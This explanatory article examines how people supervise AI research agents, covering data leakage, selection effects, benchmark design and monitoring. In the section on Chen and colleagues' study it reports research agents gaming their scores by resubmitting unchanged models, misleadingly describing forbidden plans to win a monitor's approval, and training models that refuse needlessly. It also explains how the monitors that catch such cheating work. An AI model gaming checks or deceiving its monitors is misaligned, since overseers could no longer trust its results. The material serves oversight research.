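# Human oversight of AI research agents: checking their experiments, metrics and reported results

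## What AI research agents do and what a supervisor has to judge

An AI research agent is an AI system that, with little human help, plans experiments, runs them, reads the results and decides what to do next. Most research agents work on machine learning, where experiments run entirely on computers. The core of an agent is usually a large language model (a program that produces text and code) with tools for searching papers, running code and storing files. The supervisor is the person responsible for the agent's work, and a run is one continuous piece of work on a set task. At the end of a run, the supervisor typically has a written report, some code and many files, and has to decide whether to believe the report.

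By late 2026 this work is routine at the largest AI companies, though people still steer it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reported that the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. In November METR, an outside evaluation group, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace (1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed), and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance. Anthropic redacted most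 of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how solid these estimates are.

### One run, step by step

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) studies methodological faults in AI research agents. It divides their usual workflow into four stages: generating a hypothesis, running experiments, writing the paper and reviewing it. Each stage contains several smaller decisions, which are easier to see in a hypothetical project.

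A plant-disease laboratory wants a phone app that tells farmers whether a wheat leaf has rust, a fungal disease. The laboratory has 12,000 leaf photographs, half of them showing rust, and a simple image classifier that labels about 86% of the photographs correctly. The supervisor gives a research agent these files and two days of computing time, and asks it only to make the classifier more accurate and write up what worked.

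The agent starts by choosing a question. It searches the literature, drafts ten ideas and decides to test whether the classifier improves if it trains on altered copies of the photographs, some darker, some rotated, some cropped differently. The supervisor will find that question at the top of the report. The nine other ideas may have been better, but the supervisor can judge that only if the agent wrote them down with its reasons. Some systems keep such a list by design. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, The AI Scientist, a pipeline from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities. It builds an archive of ideas, each with a title, a rationale and an experimental plan, and discards any idea that too closely resembles existing work.

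Next the agent sets up a comparison between the new method and a baseline, the existing method that the new one has to beat. It tests both on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, which is meant to let people compare methods on equal terms. The agent chooses whether to use the laboratory's own photographs or a public collection of leaf images, and how carefully to tune the old classifier. Either choice can make a mediocre idea look better than it is. For example, an old classifier with badly chosen settings is easy to beat. The report will name the benchmark and the baseline, but it probably won't list the benchmarks the agent considered and dropped, or the hours it spent tuning each classifier.

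The agent then writes code, which early on splits the photographs into 8,000 for training, 2,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing. The classifier learns from the training data, and the agent uses the validation data to compare versions during development. The test data are for the final score. Luo and colleagues insist on using them only once, because refining a method against the test set until the score looks good amounts to training on it. Held-out data must meet a stricter requirement, which is that neither the agent nor the training process can reach them. Test photographs in a folder that the agent can open don't meet this requirement, however well the agent behaves.

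An error in how the agent splits the data can invalidate every result that follows. Say the photographer took five pictures of each leaf. If the agent shuffles all 12,000 pictures at random, near-identical pictures of the same leaf will end up in both the training and the test data, and the classifier can score well by recognising leaves it has already seen. A supervisor who knows to look can find the error in a line or two of code, but it will appear in the report as "random split", which sounds like good practice.

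A classifier's score depends partly on the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the network's starting values and the order of the photographs. If repeated training of the unchanged classifier gives scores around 86% with a standard deviation of half a point, a single run at 86.7% after a change is little evidence that the change helped. The agent decides how many seeds to try, and under a two-day limit every repeat takes time that could go to a new idea. The supervisor can see the computing bill and the training curves, and can count the repeats if the agent kept the files.

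To compare versions, the agent needs a metric, which is a number that scores each result and stands in for what the supervisor wants. Here it is accuracy, the share of photographs labeled correctly. Other metrics would be just as easy to compute. A farmer may care more about the share of rusted leaves that the app catches, because a missed infection can ruin a harvest, while a false alarm only means looking at the leaf again. If the agent stores the classifier's answer for each photograph, the supervisor can compute these other metrics later.

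By the second evening the agent has tried 40 variants and has to choose one. Suppose none of them helps, and their scores vary independently with the same half-point standard deviation as before. The best score will still average about 1.1 points above the true value, because the highest of 40 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.16 standard deviations above the mean. This inflation from reporting the best of many noisy results is a selection effect. To interpret a reported 1.1-point rise in accuracy, a supervisor needs to know that the agent tried 40 variants.

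Finally, the agent writes the report, choosing the headline result, the figures and which failures to mention. The trace log is the step-by-step record of what the agent planned, ran and observed. A supervisor might read the report in twenty minutes, but reading the log of a two-day run might take longer than the run itself.

### A metric that rises while its purpose suffers

Now suppose the winning variant's gain is much larger than chance would explain. The agent widened the crop so that the classifier receives the whole photograph instead of only the leaf, and accuracy rose from 86% to 95% on both validation and test data with every seed. The code has no bug and the report is accurate.

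But most of the rusted leaves came from one research station, where the staff lay each leaf on a blue tray before photographing it, and the new classifier has learned to recognise the tray. On 500 new photographs from farms, where there are no blue trays, it gets 70% right, while the old classifier gets 82%.

This is specification gaming, also called reward hacking, which means raising a metric without serving its purpose. The term covers accidents as well as deliberate tricks. In a cruder case with the same outcome, an agent might notice the word "rust" in the file names and feed those names to the classifier, but someone reading the code would probably catch that. The tray is harder to catch because the ordinary checks all pass. Test data can expose a classifier that has memorised particular photographs, but not one that relies on a quirk shared by the test and training photographs. To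 find the quirk, the supervisor needs to use held-out data from the fields where farmers will use the app, or spend an hour looking at the pictures.

### Kinds of research agent

The wheat agent resembles an end-to-end paper writer, a system that turns an idea or a topic into a finished manuscript. Agent Laboratory is one of the two best-known open-source examples. A person supplies the research idea, and language-model agents with different roles then review the literature, agree on a plan, prepare the data, run the experiments and write the report (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025). During the experiments, the system keeps a pool of its best programs and repeatedly edits them. A language model scores each program from 0 to 1 by how well the code and its output match the plan. These scores steer the search but are only one model's assessment of the work, so the supervisor has to judge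 them as well as the final accuracy figure.

The other example needs only a broad topic from a person as its starting idea. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) splits the experiments into four stages: a working prototype, the tuning of settings, the main experiments, and ablations, which remove or change components to see which ones matter. Within each stage the system builds a tree of attempts, debugging some and refining others, and a language model picks the best one as the starting point for the next stage. The system then reruns that attempt with different random seeds and reports the mean and standard deviation. The repeats account for luck in training but not for luck in which examples are scored, since every repeat uses the same ones. Luo and colleagues also found that the selection step in both systems has access to test scores.

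The term "end-to-end" also needs care, because people may still make some of the decisions. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, separates three decisions: setting the research area, formulating a specific question, and selecting which outputs to report. In the best-known demonstrations, the system formulated the question and people made the other two decisions. Lu and colleagues selected the most promising outputs by hand at each stage, then submitted three papers for review without changing them. Fujimura set the area in a sentence or two and reported all five evaluation runs. Reporting every run gives a better idea of what a supervisor would typically get.

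In a score-climbing team, several agents work in parallel to raise one metric, and a manuscript is a by-product or absent. Anthropic ran such a team in a study of April 2026 with nine copies of its model Claude. Each copy had its own work environment, a shared forum and access to a server that scored its attempts, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The task was to train a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher, and the metric was the "performance gap recovered":

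(student's score − weak teacher's score) ÷ (strong model's full score − weak teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60, the strong model could reach 80 and the student ends at 75, the student has gained 15 of a possible 20 points, so the metric is 0.75. The nine copies beat the human researchers on this metric. According to The Decoder's headline, the results then vanished in production. This is the same gap between a score and its use as in the wheat project, though a failure to transfer does not by itself prove specification gaming. Anthropic separately reported reward hacking that its researchers had not anticipated. It concluded that the bottleneck in this kind of research is moving from proposing and executing ideas to designing evaluations on which agents can improve their scores without overfitting, which means fitting the quirks of the test instead of the problem. If that is right,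 much of the supervisor's work comes before the run starts.

Assistants with human checkpoints stop and wait for a person. Luo and colleagues name two such systems, Carl and Zochi, in which human experts must verify the output after the idea stage, after the experiments and after the write-up. Whether a system belongs to this type or to the paper writers can depend on a setting. Agent Laboratory, for example, has an autonomous mode and a "co-pilot" mode in which the user gives feedback at every stage.

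### Older safeguards and what changes with agents

People working without AI also commit all the faults of the wheat project, and science has defences against them. One is pre-registration, which means recording the hypothesis, method and analysis before seeing any result, so that nobody can later pick the analysis that came out best. Fujimura, for example, froze the system after a pilot run and pre-registered four more runs, then amended the plan to count the pilot as well after seeing the results of three of those runs. Pre-registration did not prevent the change, but it obliged Fujimura to disclose it, so readers can discount the pilot if they wish.

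Peer review, in which other researchers judge a paper before publication, mostly works from the paper alone. One of the three AI Scientist manuscripts scored 6.33 out of 10 at a workshop that accepted 70% of submissions, which was probably enough for acceptance. The reviewers complained mainly that the method was poorly justified. When Yamada and colleagues examined the same paper, they found a possible overlap between datasets that the three reviewers had not raised, a problem similar to the near-copies in the wheat project.

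Automated reviewers can read far more papers than people can, but so far they are lenient. Lu and colleagues' reviewer matched human reviewers in balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on accepted and on rejected papers), scoring 66% on conference papers from 2025. Unlike human reviewers, though, it erred mostly towards acceptance. It accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for human reviewers in an earlier consistency experiment at another conference. Schmidgall and colleagues also found automated reviewing lenient, with scores averaging 6.1 out of 10 where people gave 3.8. A supervisor who wants to filter out weak results should not rely on either reviewer alone.

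Replication means that someone else repeats the study, preferably on new data. Fujimura had an agent from a different model family rerun each study from its records. That agent found problems of interpretation in every first draft, and the research agent then fixed them. A rerun catches wrong arithmetic and missing files, but rerunning the wheat project on the same photographs would return 95% again.

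A doctoral student might try five variants where the agent tried 40, and each extra try adds to the selection effect. Agents' output also grows faster than the time people have to read it. Schmidgall and colleagues were already using agents to produce papers for $2.33 each in early 2025.

An AI research agent can keep a much better record of its work than a human laboratory, where abandoned attempts often leave no trace. For every attempt, The AI Scientist-v2 stores the plan, the script, any error, the running time, the scores, the figures and the feedback from the models that judged it. Fujimura's agent had to commit its plans to files it could add to but not rewrite, before running the experiments that used them. Luo and colleagues found that an automated auditor detects faults far more reliably with the log and the code than with the paper alone.

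Parts of such a record deserve different amounts of trust, because the commands, scores and times come from the machine while the reasons come from the agent. Fujimura notes that the agent's checks and ratings of its own ideas are its own judgments, and that nothing enforces them. In the wheat project, the log would show the supervisor the count of 40 variants and the hour when the agent widened the crop. It would not mention the blue tray, because the agent never noticed it.

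## Setting the task, the score and the safeguards before a run

Five research agents can try more than 150 methods in two days, too many for a supervisor to assess one by one. The supervisor therefore has to decide in advance what counts as success, which data the agents may use and what disqualifies a result. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which nearly all of these decisions were explicit. Research agents tried to correct ten alignment failures, meaning ways a language model behaves against the intentions of the people who build or use it. One was sycophancy, where a model gives up a correct answer because the user disagrees.

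### The task and the benchmarks

Each run targeted one failure in one small open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Four AI agents first searched the literature and wrote a shared survey of known methods. Five research agents, all running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, stopping earlier if the scores levelled off. Each agent chose a method, wrote it up and waited for a monitoring program to approve the code. It then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, submitted it for scoring and posted the result to a shared forum. After that, it began again in a fresh session, with a memory file of what it had already tried.

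Public benchmarks exist for these failures, so the task is outcome-gradable, meaning that success can be measured by a score on held-out data. But the briefing for the agents still has to define the failure as a specific behaviour. For hallucination, a model working from a document must assert only what the document supports while remaining useful. Without the requirement to be useful, a model could score perfectly by declining to answer. The briefing also forbids training the target on text from Claude or any larger model. Otherwise the target could imitate Claude's answers, and the score would reflect Claude's behaviour more than the merits of the method.

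For each failure, the agents try to raise the target's scores on three to five benchmarks. The briefing names these benchmarks and includes the current scores and hints about what would raise them, but none of the test questions. Another benchmark is held out, and the agents know that it exists but not which one it is. Three capability benchmarks are used to check that the corrected model can still answer general-knowledge questions (MMLU), solve school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and follow instructions about the form of an answer (IFEval).

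Chen and colleagues required the held-out benchmark to involve the same mechanism as the optimised benchmarks but different material. The mechanism matters because a remedy for a model that lies under pressure, for example, may not help with a model that lies because someone told it to. The material differs much more for some failures than for others. For prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing, the held-out benchmark has a new format in which the model uses tools. For power seeking, it consists of unseen games from a benchmark that the agents were already optimising. This is a weaker test because the old and new games may share quirks, as the wheat photographs shared their blue trays.

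People also had to check that each benchmark measures what its name suggests. For every candidate they read about 25 test examples and 25 model responses, looking for wrong labels and for models that had misunderstood the question. A sample of this size will reveal a widespread fault but can easily miss a rarer one. If 1 label in 20 is wrong, there is about a 28% chance that none of the 25 examples has a wrong label. Still, an hour of reading can prevent a two-day run on a bad metric. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which presents three case studies from Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, warns that the metrics in such runs often fail to capture the intent of the task.

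### How the score combines several benchmarks

For each benchmark, the evaluation computes how much of the distance to a perfect score the trained model has covered:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) ÷ (optimum − baseline)

This fraction works like the "performance gap recovered" in the April study of nine Claude copies, except that the baseline is the untrained model's score and the optimum is a perfect score of 1. A negative value means training made the model worse.

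This formula puts benchmarks with different starting points on one scale, but it magnifies noise when the baseline is high. A chance fluctuation of 0.02 is 5% of the gap between a baseline of 0.6 and the maximum score of 1, but 20% of the gap when the baseline is 0.9. Chen and colleagues excluded benchmarks on which the target already scored 0.9 or more, mainly to leave room for improvement. They also excluded those with a baseline of 0.05 or less, because a score that low may mean the model lacks an ability that a change in behaviour would not supply.

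The agents then need one number to maximise. Chen and colleagues used the geometric mean of the fractions of the gap closed on each benchmark, and a method scores zero if it leaves any optimised benchmark at or below its baseline. Suppose one method closes 0.6 of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third, while another closes 0.4 on all three. Both have an ordinary average of 0.4. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three fractions multiplied together, is 0 for the first method and 0.4 for the second.

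Scoring by the geometric mean gives an agent that maximises the score a reason to work on the benchmark where its method does worst, which is often where a superficial trick stops working. For example, with fractions of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.05 on three benchmarks, the geometric mean is 0.26. Raising the weakest fraction by 0.05 lifts the mean to 0.33, while raising one of the others by the same amount lifts it only to 0.27.

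A separate experiment shows how a narrower target can mislead. A team of agents optimised a single prompt-injection benchmark, and its best method closed 70.9% of the gap there. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks that the team had not optimised, the same method scored −11.9%, meaning it widened the gap, and 2.0%. An ordinary average over the three would score the method at about 20%, while the geometric mean would score it at zero. Chen and colleagues then repeated the experiment on jailbreaks (requests that use a disguise to get harmful help) with three teams of eight agents, each team optimising a different benchmark. All three teams raised their own scores, but on the unseen benchmarks the winners' average change was within 0.03 of zero. These experiments support using several benchmarks, but they don't compare the geometric mean with other ways of combining the scores, so the case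 for using it rests mostly on the arithmetic.

The geometric mean can also be too strict. In two larger runs, twelve agents spent a week correcting ten kinds of failure at once. The untrained models were already close to the best possible rating on most of the ten, so a method could easily leave one of them unchanged and score zero in spite of large gains elsewhere. Chen and colleagues switched to a different formula:

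score = (number of improved dimensions ÷ 10) × (geometric mean over the improved dimensions)

Under this formula, closing 0.2 of the gap on all ten dimensions scores 0.2, and so does closing 0.4 on five of them. A dimension that gets worse lowers the score no more than one that stays the same, so the runs needed an extra rule to reject any significant decline. A small improvement can also lower the score. A method that closes 0.4 on nine dimensions and nothing on the tenth scores 0.36, but if it also closes 0.01 on the tenth, it scores 0.28. A supervisor can find problems like these in a few minutes by scoring some invented results before the run starts.

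### Safeguards from submission to final scan

A separate evaluator does the scoring. In the wheat project the agent measured its own accuracy, and could have switched to a more flattering metric at the last moment. Here the agent submits a trained model and gets back the geometric mean, the fraction for each optimised benchmark, and a pass or fail on capability. Picking the best of 150 submissions partly rewards luck on those particular questions, so an agent can overfit a benchmark without seeing the test examples, although Chen and colleagues argue that it cannot. The optimised benchmarks work like the validation data in the wheat project, and the supervisor needs other data for the final verdict.

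The second safeguard stores those other, held-out data under a separate user account, and the operating system blocks the agents' account from reading them. This protects only the evaluator's copy. Many of the benchmarks are public and the agents could search the web, so the design also depends on hiding the held-out benchmark's name and checking the training code for benchmark data.

Before training, the agent has to write a short paper on its method. The paper explains why the method should work, cites at least five earlier works, and describes the training objective, data and settings, but contains no results. The system then freezes the text and attaches it to the score. This is a light form of pre-registration, but someone could still freeze 150 papers and report only the best of the 150 results.

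A frozen description is useful only if it matches what the agent ran. One monitor, also running Claude Opus 4.8, reads the code and rejects methods that use benchmark data or learn from a larger model. Another compares the code with the paper and rejects the method if the two differ in substance or if the paper omits something a reader would need to repeat the work. Approval covers only one exact version of the code, so any edit requires a new review, and the evaluator does not score unapproved methods. In eight cases an agent described a forbidden plan misleadingly to try to get it approved, but none of these methods reached the top three on its leaderboard.

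After each run, another monitor scans every trace log, including the agent's written reasoning. The logs are too long for a model to read at once, so the monitor splits each log into chunks and rates each chunk for suspicion from 1 to 5. The highest rating becomes the rating for the whole log, so one bad step is enough to flag it. Claude Opus 4.8 then reads the flagged logs in full.

The scan found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of the 39, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format. Some cases fall into more than one category. One resubmission reached a top three by chance, but none of the 39 became a method that the study reports.

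Rerunning a method is good practice if the agent reports all the scores, and becomes cheating only when it keeps only the highest. A supervisor could remove most of the incentive to cheat this way by setting the evaluator, before the run, to average repeated submissions of the same model.

The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught, and the study gives no estimate of how much it missed. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the scan caught most of it, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning. That seems reasonable for this model, but it is indirect evidence of how well the monitor works. A supervisor could estimate this directly by planting known violations in the logs and counting how many the monitor finds.

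### What the agents achieved

The best accepted methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on the optimised benchmarks. In the table, "reward hacking" refers to the behaviour of the small target model, not to cheating by the research agents.

| Failure | Behaviour the agents tried to correct | Held-out test | Gap closed on optimised benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the user's goal | Text-adventure choices between reward and ethics | 96% |
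| Deception | Stating a known falsehood under pressure | A different deception benchmark | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data | Tasks that involve using tools | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helping with disguised harmful requests | An unseen family of attacks | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the text | Two-person scenes with new occupations | 60% |
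| Privacy violation | Revealing or misusing personal information | An unseen regulation from a benchmark already in use | 57% |
| Power seeking | Harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | Unseen games from a benchmark already in use | 41% |
| Hallucination | Claims that the source does not support | Checking summaries for consistency | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | Science questions | 39% |
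| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's stated belief | A new dataset with repeated pushback | 26% |

The selection effect probably inflates these percentages somewhat. The held-out results are more convincing. For each failure, Chen and colleagues tested the leaderboard's top method and the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The top method did better in all ten cases.

They then used the held-out scores to choose among the leading methods for two further tests. The first applied the chosen method to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the gains persisted. This test isn't fully independent, because it used the same held-out benchmark that had helped to pick the method. The second was an audit with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents difficult scenarios and talks to the target, and a judge model rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. Nobody had selected methods on their Petri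 results, so this is the cleanest test in the study. The corrected models did better than the untrained ones for almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns. However, Claude models served as auditor and judge as well as research agents and monitors, so a shared blind spot could affect several of the checks at once.

The audits also cast doubt on the value of the last gains in benchmark score. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from the bottom, middle and top of the leaderboard. On deception, the untrained model had a harm rating of 7.5. A method near the bottom raised it to 8.1, even though its benchmark score was positive. A method near the middle lowered it to 5.4, and the winner got 5.7, a difference within the margin of error. On prompt injection, the ratings were 8.7 for the untrained model, 2.5 for the middle method and 2.1 for the winner.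 Four methods for each of two failures are too few to show whether the returns flatten, but the results are a good reason to audit a few methods partway through a run, before spending another day on small gains.

An early follow-up used a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, to correct an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released model. But the agent was optimising the Petri score itself, so the 65% lacks the independent check that the main experiment had. A supervisor who makes an audit score the agent's target needs a different audit to check the result.

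The agents also beat 28 human researchers, who had up to eight hours to design a method for one of seven failures. The best agent method outscored the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of work on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, since the human researchers could not revise their ideas after submitting them. Scoring by geometric mean probably widened the gap, because an idea that misses one benchmark scores zero and only the agents could see the zero and fix it. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. Giving agents a human idea as a starting point did not improve their scores. However, people had already chosen the failures, the benchmarks and the rules.

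### Losses that the capability check lets through

A method fails the capability check only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on one of the three capability benchmarks lies entirely below the untrained model's interval. The benchmarks are small, with 300 questions for general knowledge, 200 for mathematics and 200 for instruction-following, so the intervals are wide. If the untrained model follows 70% of 200 instructions correctly and the trained model 60%, their intervals are roughly 64% to 76% and 53% to 67%. These overlap, so the method passes despite the 10-point drop.

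Chen and colleagues estimate that the check can miss a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points, and state that it rules out a collapse but doesn't show that capability is unchanged. With their own winning methods, instruction-following fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Mathematics fell by 10 points for the model corrected for reward hacking, while general knowledge held steady or improved in eight cases. Any one drop in instruction-following could be chance, but if training had no real effect and the ten results were independent, all ten would fall only about once in a thousand times. That figure overstates the evidence, because the results share test prompts and some share a target model. Still, the most likely explanation is that these methods made the models somewhat worse at following instructions.

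The study's wording has moved towards this reading. In August 2026 its title was *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and its abstract described the methods as "preserving general capability". By November, Chen and colleagues had replaced "preserving" with "largely preserving" in the abstract, dropped "Reliably" from the title and added "Well-characterized" to it. They also removed a remark that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works, and now refer to benchmarks and evaluations that people specify beforehand. The new description is more accurate, because people chose the benchmarks and language models grade the answers on some of them. In November, Anthropic still wrote in its own summary that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities", which the instruction-following results contradict.

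Because both models answer the same 200 prompts, the supervisor can get a better check with little extra computing by comparing their answers prompt by prompt. If the trained model fails 30 prompts that the untrained one got right, and gets 10 right that the untrained one failed, the net loss is 10 points with a standard error of about 3. That is strong evidence of a real decline, even though the two models' separate confidence intervals overlap. The supervisor can also set the largest acceptable loss in advance and accept a method only if the data rule out a bigger one. Measuring a difference to within 3 points without pairing the answers would take about 1,800 prompts per model, which is too slow for every one of 150 attempts but practical for the final few.

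The week-long runs on ten failures had a more sensitive check for a shortcut that Chen and colleagues had foreseen. A model can look safer on every dimension by refusing more requests, including harmless ones. They rated needless refusals in the same audit conversations on a scale from 1 to 10, and rejected any model that refused measurably more than the untrained one. In the run on a 32-billion-parameter model, 69 of 73 rejected submissions failed this check. The best rejected model scored 48.0 out of 100 on safety, against 21.6 for the best accepted one, so without the check the supervisor would have picked a model that refuses too much.

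Even the accepted winner barely passed. The lower end of its confidence interval for needless refusals was 1.024, exactly the limit, so it probably refuses slightly more than the untrained model did. Agents that search hard for a higher score will tend to use all the loss the rules allow, so a supervisor should set each limit at a level that would be acceptable in the final result.

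## Which questions, methods and benchmarks agents choose

In the ten-failures study, people picked the failures, the benchmarks and the scoring rule, so the agents only had to choose methods. Supervisors often also let an agent choose which datasets to test on, which metric to report and sometimes which question to ask. A poor choice of any of these is hard to spot later, because every step that follows it can be correct.

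### Benchmarks and metrics

An agent might pick a benchmark only because it is famous. To rule this out, Luo and colleagues invented a task that no language model could have read about. Each example is a row of symbols, and each symbol has one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule accepts or rejects the row. The rule might require exactly three triangles, a red symbol in fourth place and an even number of squares. A classifier has to learn the rule from labelled examples.

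The researchers built 20 datasets of this kind, ranked by difficulty. Each step up in difficulty comes from only one change, which is a more complex rule, a larger set of symbols or longer rows. The agents had to choose four datasets without knowing the ranking. They saw 20 random five-letter names, reshuffled for every run, each with an invented "best previous score" that was high for easy datasets and low for hard ones.

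Agent Laboratory chose the first four datasets on the list in 82.4% of the 945 runs in which it made a selection. A random choice of four would produce that set about once in 4,845 runs. Removing the previous scores made little difference (79.6%). The list was in random order, so this habit did not favour easy datasets in the experiment, but a supervisor's own list might well begin with the oldest or easiest ones. Shuffling the list is better, though the selection is then random rather than reasoned.

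The AI Scientist-v2 chose the easiest datasets more often when it could see previous scores. Without the scores, its choices were spread about evenly over five levels of difficulty, with 18.0% at the easiest level. With them, 47.1% were at the easiest level, and the share at the second-hardest level fell from 18.2% to 9.0%. Luo and colleagues took these choices from research plans, before any experiment, so the system can't have been picking datasets on which its own method had already done well. It may favour easy problems, or it may treat a high previous score as the sign of an established benchmark. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the scores fell as difficulty rose. In either case, the supervisor can withhold previous scores until the agent has committed to its datasets.

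Many plans named no dataset, although the prompt asked for four. Only 350 of the 1,000 plans written with the scores in view made an explicit choice, as did 308 of the 1,000 written without them. When a plan did not specify a dataset, the system occasionally made one up. A supervisor should send back any plan without a named dataset before the agent runs anything.

To test how agents choose metrics, Luo and colleagues defined two equally reasonable versions of accuracy. In the shape-weighted version, a correct answer on a row with four different shapes counts four times as much as one on a row with a single shape. The colour-weighted version does the same for colours. They then corrupted some test labels so that one metric would be lower than the other, and an agent trying to make its results look good would report the higher one.

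Agent Laboratory's choice of metric depended on the order in which the task description listed them. When the shape-weighted metric came first, the system used only that metric in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it made the results look worse. When the colour-weighted metric came first, the system used both in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist-v2 often used both, but in 16 of 40 runs it used neither and reported something else, such as the training loss. Luo and colleagues found no sign of deliberate cherry-picking. The results are still arbitrary, but a supervisor can avoid the problem by naming the main metric and requiring the system to report the others as well.

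Luo and colleagues ran both systems in 2025, mostly with the systems' default language models, which are far weaker than current ones. Nobody seems to have repeated these tests with 2026 models, so the results are best read as a list of faults to look for rather than as current rates. *DataSense-Bench* (2026) tests which training data frontier models select. It warns that repeatedly selecting data for the best overall score could exclude rare but important cases, and concludes that people still need to review these choices.

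### When agents settle on the same methods

A team of agents can run hundreds of experiments and still try only two or three basic approaches. The usual measure of this is Shannon entropy, which is high when ideas are spread evenly over many categories and zero when they all fall into one:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of ideas in category i, and H is in bits. Suppose eight agents work on four kinds of method. With two agents on each kind, H is 2 bits. With five agents on one kind and one on each of the others, H falls to about 1.55 bits. The effective number of methods, 2 to the power H, is easier to interpret. It is 4 in the first case and about 2.9 in the second.

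In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the April study of nine Claude copies, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used this measure to compare two teams of nine agents. Each agent on one team received its own loosely worded research direction, such as using tools that examine a model's internals or reweighting the training data. The other team received none. At every step, Claude sorted the agents' current ideas into eleven families of method. The undirected team's ideas were soon concentrated in a few families, especially self-training, in which a model learns from labels it produced itself. The directed team kept exploring a wider range of methods, improved faster and finished with a higher score. According to Anthropic, the undirected team still reached almost triple the human baseline.

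In the ten-failures study the agents converged even more strongly. On sycophancy, Chen and colleagues found that 98% of the methods trained the small model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on an approach that Wei and colleagues published in 2023. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this convergence to the dominant literature. The set-up probably contributed too, since all five agents read the same survey and leaderboard. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), ten agents working in parallel with identical prompts also produced a concentrated set of proposals.

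These figures depend heavily on the choice of categories. About 74% of the methods in the main sycophancy run also used activation steering, which shifts a model's internal signals in a chosen direction, so the 98% hides some variety. Measuring differences in wording has the opposite problem, because it can miss a loss of variety. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) followed an agent that repeatedly edited machine-learning code. The surface diversity of its edits stayed between 0.66 and 0.68, while the entropy of the underlying methods fell from 1.76 nats at the 30th iteration to 1.18 at the 300th, equivalent to going from about 5.8 equally common methods to 3.3. A supervisor skimming the proposals would have missed this narrowing.

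Convergence often doesn't hurt an agent's score. In the ten-failures study, Chen and colleagues found no correlation between breadth of exploration and performance, and the average run reached about 80% of its final score in the first quarter of its attempts. *FML-bench* (2026), a comparison of six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks, found that early convergence and focused exploration were associated with better final results, while the diversity of solutions was not.

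But an agent can also settle on an idea too early. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) describes "idea basins", where separate runs on the same task level off at quite different scores and extra computing time doesn't help much. It proposes periodically splitting a run into several branches. Each branch keeps the accumulated files but starts with an empty conversation, and after a fixed period the agent continues from the branch with the highest score. On thirteen long tasks, this beat a single unbroken run with the same amount of computing.

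These results are consistent if narrowing is harmless while a search is still improving and harmful once it has stalled. *FML-bench* gives some direct support for this. Simple step-by-step improvement tended to work well when there were many ways to improve, and broader search tended to work well when there were few. An agent that broadened its search only when progress stopped beat the other six. A supervisor can therefore leave a converging team alone while its score on validation data is still rising, and step in when the score levels off.

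Variety can also help reveal shared flaws, a benefit these scores don't capture. If all 40 variants in the wheat project change how the program crops the photographs, all 40 may depend on the blue tray. A different kind of method could fail differently and so expose the problem.

### Loose directions and specific ideas

Wen and colleagues' result suggests that people should point agents in different directions, but Chen and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They gave agents one human-written idea in each of 30 runs and let agents choose their own direction in another 30. Agents given an idea were told to implement it faithfully, then improve it, and to abandon it if something else clearly worked better after a fair try. The two groups performed about equally well.

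Chen and colleagues tested whether one idea per run was too little variety. They ran three kinds of team on jailbreaks, seven times each: teams with no human idea, teams whose five agents shared one idea, and teams whose five agents each had a different idea. The different ideas widened the search at first, to 1.9 bits compared with 1.5 for the shared idea, but the advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, or about 1.3 effective methods. The unguided teams finished slightly ahead, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

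Both findings can be true, because the studies gave agents different kinds of help. A direction such as "reweight the data" rules out little and leaves the agent to find a version that works, whereas a specific idea specifies one approach before anyone has seen a result. When Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, progress was much worse than with loose directions, partly because the pool was itself full of self-training and partly because many ideas that sounded principled failed in practice. Chen and colleagues' agents could drop a bad idea, which may be why human ideas did no harm in that study.

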